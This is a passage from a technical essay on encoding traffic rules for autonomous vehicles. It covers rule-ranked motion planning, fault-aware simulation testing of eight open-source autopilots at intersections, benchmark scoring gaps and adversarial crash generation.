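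The rule must also cover two vehicles that enter at the same instant. Deciding which of them should have given way requires going back to the last moment when one of them could still have stopped, and a rule that does this is a version of the RSS rule for crossing routes. The "since" operator of temporal logic can refer back to that moment, so one formal language can express both kinds of rule, though someone still has to write both.

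### When a car cannot keep every rule

A designer who adopts both frameworks and adds a duty to pedestrians will face situations in which every available manoeuvre breaks a rule. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that writing an exception for each situation in advance is often intractable. They instead use minimum-violation planning, which ranks the rules and looks for the manoeuvre that breaks the less important ones, and breaks them as little as possible.

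Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for this purpose in 2019. A rulebook scores how badly a drive violates each rule and ranks the rules by importance, though it may leave some pairs unranked. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, it violates some higher-ranked rule less badly. If too many pairs are unranked, two drives can be incomparable.

Halder and colleagues rank all twelve of their rules, so their planner can compare any two drives. The highest rules cover the car's physical limits, collisions and making way for an ambulance. The seventh forbids being in an intersection while another vehicle has priority, which resembles the conflicting-green rule. Keeping to the schedule comes last. None of the twelve forbids stopping in the intersection. The tenth requires the car to keep up with traffic except behind a slow vehicle, so the car in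 the queue case would not break it.

The planner rounds each violation to a whole-number level and compares the levels rule by rule, starting with the most important. Without rounding, a difference of 0.001 in how much two drives violated an important rule would decide the comparison, no matter how badly the preferred drive broke less important rules.

#### One ranking applied to the emergency stop

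Suppose the ego vehicle in the emergency stop brakes because a pedestrian has stepped onto the crosswalk at its exit. The ego vehicle is 8 m from the oncoming lane and travelling at 9 m/s. The lane is 3.5 m wide, and the crosswalk starts 4 m beyond it and is 3 m deep. An oncoming car is 42 m from the crossing point and travelling at 12 m/s, and the pedestrian will reach the ego vehicle's path in 3 s. In the levels below, a collision counts as 1, failing to give way to the pedestrian counts as 1, and standing in the oncoming lane counts as 1 per metre blocked, rounded up and capped at 3.

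| Plan | Collision | Pedestrian | Standing in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully and stop 2.8 m into the lane | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Brake gently and stop at the crosswalk, with the rear 0.5 m in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drive on and clear the crosswalk after 2.6 s | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the ranking is collision first, then giving way to the pedestrian, then standing in the lane. Halder and colleagues combine a plan's levels for these rules into a single number by giving each rule its own block of binary digits. Here the collision level is multiplied by 8, the pedestrian level by 4 and the standing level by 1. The three plans score 3, 1 and 4, and the lowest score wins, so the car brakes gently. Standing in the lane adds at most 3 to the score, so it can never outweigh a failure to give way to the pedestrian, which adds at least 4.

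Swapping the last two rules makes standing count 2 and the pedestrian 1. The scores become 6, 2 and 1, so the car drives on in front of the pedestrian. A rulebook that left those two rules unranked would still rule out full braking, which is worse than gentle braking under either order, but it would not determine whether the car should brake gently or drive on.

The zeros in the collision column depend on the oncoming driver braking, as the proof by Haydon and colleagues assumes. The planner of Halder and colleagues instead forecasts that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. Under that forecast, the oncoming car would reach the blocked part of the lane after 3.5 s. A planner that looked that far ahead would predict a crash for both braking plans and drive on under either ranking. A ranking therefore can't replace RSS's assumption about who will yield.

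In a simulated left turn at a busy intersection, the planner moved the car aside for an ambulance, returned it to its lane, braked hard when another driver cut in, and then followed that driver across. It took 0.38 s on average to find a plan over 1,750 test scenarios, and a car at 9 m/s travels 3.4 m in that time. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve each deliberate violation, and that the car carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if neither approves it. In the emergency stop, the car is less than a second from the oncoming lane, so a human could not approve the violation in time.

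#### Who decides the ranking

Whether a pedestrian's right of way matters more than a clear lane is a value judgement. Programmers arguably have no mandate to make it, but any car's behaviour when the two conflict already reflects such a judgement, and a written ranking at least lets others read it. Many planners add up weighted penalties instead. According to Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, such sums obscure the priorities, and changing a single weight can alter the behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

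I find the reply persuasive for the order of the rules and weaker for the numbers underneath.

The planner's rounding thresholds determine when two violations count as equal, and a badly placed threshold can reverse the choice between two plans. A regulator who sees only the ranked list would miss this. Halder and colleagues also cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret rules written in signal temporal logic.

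Lercher and colleagues leave the ranking to the regulator. They work on ships, whose collision regulations, the COLREGS, set duties between two vessels at a time. With three vessels, those duties can conflict. One ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and turn away for another crossing its path. The regulations put avoiding a collision above both duties but do not rank the two against each other, so the researchers' legal guideline does not either. An operator may add priorities where the law sets none but may not override those it does set.

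The ships then play a mathematical game in which each chooses a path and judges the outcome by its own ranking. An outcome is an equilibrium if no ship can do better by changing only its own path. Lercher and colleagues prove that private priorities can remove equilibria from the legal set but never add any. In one three-ship encounter, 102 equilibria were legal. Adding each ship's preference for a short path to its goal left 17, and two further private priorities reduced these to 11 and then 6.

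The same reasoning would apply to the all-way stop. If each car's only objective is to obey the law, two cars that both wait forever are in equilibrium, because neither breaks a rule. If getting across is also an objective, waiting forever is no longer an equilibrium, since either car would gain by going. Two equilibria remain, one with each car going first, and a tie-breaking rule that both know in advance selects one.

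The ranking also makes an audit possible. For each broken rule, a program checks the other paths the ship could have taken. It classifies the violation as forced if every path that does better on that rule does worse on another rule that ranks higher or has no ranking relative to it. In seven simulated encounters of two to four ships, no ships collided and every violation was forced. The researchers then made one ship ignore the law and steer straight for its goal. The audit identified that ship in three of four trials, and in the fourth the straight course was lawful.

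Under this audit, gentle braking in the emergency stop with the pedestrian would count as forced, because the only plan that blocks less of the lane fails to give way to the pedestrian. Full braking would count as avoidable, although it is the proper response in the proof by Haydon and colleagues. The result depends on which alternatives the auditor lists. The ships chose from a fixed list of paths before each encounter began, but a car has to find its alternatives in the second before it reaches the lane.

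## Testing driving systems against the rules

An auditor can fault a driving system for breaking a rule only if the system had a lawful alternative. After an ordinary drive, the auditor has to search for one. In simulation, a tester can choose a starting point that guarantees that one exists.

### Hard but fair starting points

A test shows little if a reckless car would pass it. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) describe two cars heading for the same merging point at the same constant speed. They count a collision when both cars are within 5 m of the point at once, which happens only if their starting distances from it differ by 10 m or less. If a tester draws both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, a car that never brakes for the other car passes 81% of the tests.

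A test is unfair if no driver could pass it. Many test generators steer the surrounding vehicles with scripts that cut in or break traffic rules, and most of the resulting crashes can be the other vehicle's fault. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 crashes from one such generator, AV-Fuzzer, that found the scripted vehicles at fault in 151. Another method placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed, and those vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 crashes. Crash counts can also include the same failure many times. A tool called DoppelTest produced 52 crashes, of which only four were distinct.

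Li and colleagues instead start from the inequalities of the clearance condition. They need to know how far the vehicle travels while stopping from a given speed, how long it takes to cover a given distance at full acceleration, and how fast it is going by then. If a driving program's acceleration rules are public, the researchers calculate these values from them. Otherwise they measure the values, for example by moving an obstacle farther away until the car stops without hitting it.

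The same team's *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* applies this to Autoware, an open-source driving program. At 5 m/s, a car driven by Autoware needs 4.8 m to stop, so the test starts with the car 4.8 m before the line, just as the light turns yellow. The critical zone is 24 m long, the yellow lasts 3 s and the all-red 2 s. To clear the zone before the cross traffic gets a green light, the car must cover 28.8 m in 5 s. At full acceleration, it takes about 4.3 s and leaves the zone at about 8.7 m/s. At that speed it needs 11.7 m to stop.

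The tester parks a car 11.7 m past the zone. Autoware can either brake at once and stop at the line, or accelerate fully and stop just behind the parked car. If it does neither and breaks a rule, Autoware is at fault. If the parked car were any closer, Autoware could still stop at the line.

### Four modular autopilots at a traffic light

In 2024 the team tested four modular autopilots, which use separate programs to perceive the road, plan a path and control the car. They were Autoware, Apollo from the Chinese company Baidu, and the autopilots built into the driving simulators CARLA and LGSVL. Each car started at a speed between 0 and 20 m/s, at exactly its braking distance from the line. The parked car stood between 0 and 320 m past the zone, and the researchers added tests around the distances at which the autopilot switched from stopping to crossing.

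At every step of the simulation, a program checked the conflicting-green rule, the no-stopping rule and a ban on entering on red. It also checked that two vehicles were never in the zone together.

| Autopilot | Tests | Tests with a violation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 61 | 17 | In the zone during the cross traffic's green in 16 tests; entered on red in 4 |
| Autoware | 60 | 10 | In the zone during the cross traffic's green in all 10; entered on red in 2 |
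| CARLA | 56 | 0 | Always stopped at the line when it started at 10 m/s or more |
| LGSVL | 53 | 53 | Stopped inside the zone every time |

The overall failure rate is 80 in 230, or 35%, but two-thirds of the failures belong to LGSVL. Without it, the rate is 15%.

These percentages don't estimate how often a car would fail in traffic. When the light turned yellow while Apollo was stopped at the line, it set off every time, although it needs about 5.4 s to cross 24 m and had only 5 s. The researchers ran this test with the parked car at nine distances, so nine of Apollo's 17 violations are the same failure. The extra tests near the point where the car switches from stopping to crossing probably raise the rate further, because most failures occur there. The useful result is the list of starting states from which a car broke a rule although it had a lawful option.

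The autopilots broke the conflicting-green rule in 29 tests, but the car had also entered on red in only five of them. A check for red-light running alone would have missed the other 24. Many of these cars entered on yellow and then had to slow down for the parked car. Apollo did this at 15 m/s when the parked car was no more than 20 m past the zone, and Apollo was still in the zone when the cross traffic's light changed.

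Autoware failed at 5 m/s for a different reason, because it didn't accelerate hard enough to leave in time. It failed with the parked car at 11.7 m, the hardest crossing by the team's calculation, but also at 40 m and 45 m, where it had plenty of room. It succeeded only when the car was at 50 m or more.

CARLA's autopilot broke no rule, but at 10, 15 and 20 m/s it stopped even when the road beyond the zone was clear for 320 m. The researchers call this over-cautious, though a test of safety rules alone would rank this autopilot first.

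#### Two limits of the traffic-light test

The study's verdicts assume a permissive yellow law, since they count a timely crossing as correct even though every test begins as the light turns yellow, with the car just able to stop. In Germany and in the US states with similar laws, a driver who can stop safely must do so. At 15 m/s, Apollo starts 31.7 m from the line, and a car braking at the German formula's limit of 4 m/s² stops in 28 m, so a driver in Germany would have to stop.

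The crossing calculated to be hardest is also not always the hardest possible. At 10 m/s, Apollo starts 17.3 m from the line. The calculation assumes full acceleration, so the car leaves the zone at about 15 m/s and needs 32.2 m of free road to stop. But a car that holds 10 m/s clears the zone in 4.1 s and needs only 17.3 m. Apollo crossed lawfully with the parked car at 25 m and 30 m but failed at 20 m. Passing at 32.2 m therefore doesn't show that a system can handle every crossing a good driver could manage.

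Any unrealistic values in the software also carry over to the starting points. CARLA's autopilot can stop from 15 m/s in 15.8 m, an average deceleration of 7.1 m/s², which is about twice the 3.4 m/s² in Bozga and Sifakis's examples. The researchers acknowledge that results for an autopilot with excessive braking or acceleration have limited value.

#### Yield signs

The same four autopilots did worse at a yield sign, where they also had to judge a vehicle approaching on the priority road at 80 km/h. They failed 1,819 of 3,622 tests (50%). Crashes accounted for 221 of those failures, so a tester who counted only crashes would have missed most of them. The autopilots broke the no-stopping rule in 719 tests.

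Apollo often broke the rules by creeping into the zone and stopping there to let the priority vehicle pass. Some of these violations depend on the size of the zone, because a car that waits a metre or two inside a 24 m zone may still be clear of the other vehicle's path. Apollo was also too cautious about crossing from rest. It crossed ahead of the priority vehicle only when that vehicle was more than 240 m away, twice the 120 m it needed.

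Autoware's eight crashes are harder to excuse. Autoware began to cross, accelerated, then braked and stopped where the two routes meet, when the other vehicle no longer had time to stop. Bozga and Sifakis's policy is meant to prevent this by never letting a car return to the caution phase once it has committed to crossing.

### Four end-to-end systems

An end-to-end system uses a trained neural network to turn camera images and other sensor data into a path or into steering and speed commands. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* applies the same method to four such systems: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. LMDrive is built on a large language model, and InterFuser adds a conventional safety module that adjusts the speed at which the car follows the network's planned path. The zone was 20 m long, and the yellow and all-red times were again 3 s and 2 s.

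All four driving systems are slow. On an empty freeway, MILE and LMDrive reached 6.5 m/s, InterFuser 5 m/s and Transfuser 4 m/s (about 14 km/h). The researchers warn that low top speeds can hide faults that would appear at higher speeds.

| System | Result at the traffic light |
|---|---|
| InterFuser | Broke a rule in 6.7% of tests, all near the switch from stopping to crossing |
| MILE | Broke a rule in 16.0% of tests near that switch, and in another 7.3% that were easier than tests it had passed |
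| Transfuser | Stopped at the line in every test |
| LMDrive | Failed from both starting speeds, wherever the parked car stood |

The percentages come from Li and colleagues, who later compared all eight autopilots. They class LMDrive's result as a safety failure in their table, but write in their discussion that LMDrive left its planned route at intersections.

They also class Transfuser's stops as performance failures, which seems harsh. Transfuser starts 1.9 m from the line and has to cover 21.9 m, which takes 5.5 s at its top speed of 4 m/s. It has only 5 s, so stopping was its only lawful option. The fault lies in its top speed, which is too low for the intersection.

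At the yield sign, InterFuser, MILE and Transfuser failed 60% to 72% of tests, while the modular autopilots failed 39% to 58%. The 39% is Autoware's failure rate, calculated from the 2024 counts. The later table lists 61.2% for Autoware, which matches the share of tests it passed.

End-to-end systems can also behave differently from one run to the next, so the researchers ran most tests five times. In one yield-sign test, Transfuser started from rest with the parked car 80 m away. One run ended in a crash, two in a blocked road, and two in a stop inside the zone shared with the other vehicle.

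#### A benchmark that leaves out the rules

Developers had already evaluated the four end-to-end systems on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores simulated drives along fixed routes. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each incident. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, while a crash with another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6 and a crash with a fixed object by 0.65. Each red light the car runs costs a factor of 0.7, and each stop sign it ignores a factor of 0.8. A car that finishes its route but runs two red lights scores 49. None of these penalties covers stopping inside an intersection, so a car that did so at every junction and still finished in time would lose no points for it.

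The score also doesn't account for fault. In five of the benchmark's ten types of staged situation, another road user breaks the rules or the road is abnormal. In one of them, the cross traffic gets a green light at the same time as the tested car. According to Li and colleagues, the tested system was not responsible for 25 of 104 crashes in one evaluation. A system can therefore lose points for crashes that nobody could have avoided. It can also break the no-stopping rule without losing points.

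### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testers usually assume that a system which passes a hard test will pass the easier versions. If a car stops safely behind a parked car 12 m past the zone, it ought to manage with 40 m. Li and colleagues call a system "rational" if this assumption holds for it. They define test A as harder than test B if every response that is safe in A is also safe in B, but not the reverse. Moving the parked car closer to the zone makes a test harder because it removes safe responses and adds none.

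Five of the eight autopilots broke this pattern in at least one type of scenario, passing a test and then breaking a safety rule in an easier one. These were all four end-to-end systems and one modular autopilot, Apollo, which did so in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. At traffic lights, only MILE broke the pattern, in the 7.3% of tests shown above.

Small changes that should not matter could also change the outcome. LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 m away. When the researchers added a second vehicle 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although it could still have merged safely ahead of the first. Some autopilots passed a test and then failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map.

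One of Apollo's lapses has a more ordinary explanation. When it joined a priority road from 15 m/s, it often went ahead of a vehicle that started 65 to 85 m away but waited for one that started 90 to 150 m away. The vehicle on the priority road was also running Apollo. When that vehicle started farther away, it had time to move sideways within its lane and pass, but when it started closer, it stopped and let the merging car go. The starting distance changed the other vehicle's behaviour as well as the room to merge, so a fair comparison has to fix that vehicle's movements in advance.

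#### What a pass no longer proves

A test at a yield sign has four variables: the tested car's distance and speed, and the distances of the approaching vehicle and the parked one. If a system is rational, a tester can fix the first two, find the hardest values of the others, and assume that a system that passes there will also pass every easier case. If the system is not rational, a pass shows only that it handled that one test, and it may still fail in any of the cases that seem easier.

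Testers also assume that a car which completes a manoeuvre safely would do so if it started from any point along the way. Li and colleagues call this "determinacy". All eight autopilots violated it when accelerating, and seven violated it when braking. When Apollo brakes from 20 m/s, it needs another 20.4 m to stop after slowing to 15 m/s, but it needs 31.7 m if it starts braking at 15 m/s.

CARLA's autopilot can accelerate differently from the same position and speed depending on whether it started there, and this can cause a crash. In one test, it started 11.05 m before the zone at 5 m/s and crossed safely ahead of an approaching vehicle, reaching 6.3 m/s after 2.7 m. When the researchers started a new test from that position and speed, with the other vehicle where it had been at that moment, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided.

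Part of this problem arises because the tests leave acceleration out of a car's starting state. Apollo's braking force builds up gradually, so a car already braking hard at 15 m/s has a different stopping distance from one that has not touched the brakes. Including acceleration would remove the contradiction between Apollo's two braking distances, but the tests would then have another variable to cover.

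Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot give strong guarantees for current autopilots and that developers should design for both properties, though they doubt that anyone can ensure rationality in an end-to-end system. Their argument concerns only what a tester can infer from passed tests. A failure in a fair test is still a failure, whatever the system does elsewhere. A tester can also still estimate a failure rate from a random sample that resembles real traffic, but this statistical estimate needs as much data as counting miles does.

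A developer can also make testing easier by letting a simple program control entry to the intersection, as in Hasuo's arrangement with a supervisor. The tester then needs to show that the simple program is rational and determinate and that the complex driving program cannot override it.

### A safety library with the wrong rule

A supervisor helps only if it has a rule for the situation. In the tests by Karimi and Duggirala (2022) mentioned earlier, CARLA's autopilot drove dangerously at an intersection while an RSS library applied the car-following rule. Their method, as Li and colleagues describe it, starts from a safe scene and adds vehicles so that the original plan no longer works, while a solver checks that some safe plan remains. The failure is little evidence against the RSS theorem, because the library used the wrong rule and the theorem's conditions for crossing routes differ from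 those for a single lane. But it does show that a buyer or regulator who is told a car is "supervised by RSS" would also have to know which rules the supervisor contains and how it recognizes when each applies.

### Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided

Li and colleagues use calculations to make a test fair before it starts. Another approach is to generate crashes first and then check whether a careful driver would have avoided them. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* does this with a program called CARS, which takes control of one vehicle near the tested car and drives it to cause a collision.

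At every step, CARS scores the surrounding vehicles by how much of a threat each could pose. It switches attackers only when another vehicle has had the highest score for several steps, which happens in 12% to 16% of simulated drives. A generative model trained on real traffic proposes several plausible paths for the attacking vehicle. The researchers then refine the model by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it for crashes that the tested car should have avoided.

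A crash counts as the tested system's fault if a reference driver would have avoided it in the same encounter. The main reference driver is a version of the careful-driver model in UN Regulation No. 157 that brakes harder as danger grows. A Japanese model and RSS serve as cross-checks.

| Reference driver | Share of generated crashes it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| UN model | 88.7% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% |
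| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of them | 2.2% |

These figures are for city traffic from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The best rival generator reached only about half the share under the UN model. The result also held when two other planning programs were tested, with shares of 87.8% and 86.0%.

Fault still depends partly on which model is used as the reference driver. For 24% of the crashes, at least one model would have avoided the collision and at least one would not. A developer and a regulator who use different models could therefore disagree about fault in these crashes. Choosing the reference driver, much like choosing the parameters of RSS, means deciding how much skill society expects from a car.

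The method is weaker where routes curve and cross. Under the UN model, the share was 57.5% in recorded traffic from German roundabouts, compared with 76.4% on Chinese highways. The researchers note that the reference drivers mainly brake along their path, which resolves fewer conflicts when vehicles approach from the side. A crash classed as unavoidable might have been avoided by steering or by waiting before entry.

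CARS also looks only for collisions. If a car stops in the middle of an intersection and everyone else brakes in time, CARS won't report it, even though the car broke the no-stopping rule. The critical-case tests would catch that stop, but they cover only a few vehicles in a few set scenes, whereas CARS can find conflicts among several vehicles that nobody thought to set up.

### From simulated intersections to real ones

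Li and colleagues test under "nominal conditions", meaning that the vehicle has no defects, road markings and signals are clear, there are no temporary roadworks, and everybody else obeys the rules. These conditions make it easy to assign fault, but they exclude much of what has caused trouble on public roads, such as the manually controlled intersections behind part of Waymo's November 2026 recall. To include such intersections, a tester would have to add a traffic officer's signals to the scene and rewrite the rules that depend on the colour of the light.

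The method does apply to some other problems seen on the road. The two Waymos that stood at an intersection for 50 minutes resemble CARLA's autopilot, which stopped at the line whether or not the road beyond it was clear. Waiting at the line breaks neither occupancy rule, so a test has to record missed chances to cross as well as violations, as these studies do.

The eight autopilots are open software, mostly from research, so their failure rates do not directly measure how commercial fleets perform. The researchers expect the objection that industrial systems are built with more care. They reply that their findings match what people observe on real roads, which is suggestive but does not measure how often commercial systems fail. The stronger argument for the method is that a company or regulator could repeat it cheaply. The traffic-light test could be run on a closed track with a signal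 of known timings, a stationary dummy car and a vehicle whose braking and acceleration the testers have measured.

On a track, the tester would have to leave a margin. If the vehicle needs 33 m to stop on dry asphalt, starting it at exactly 33 m is unfair when the surface is slightly damp, because it may have no lawful option. Starting a few metres farther back gives it one again but also makes the test easier. If the system is not rational, passing the easier test would not show how it behaves at the limit.
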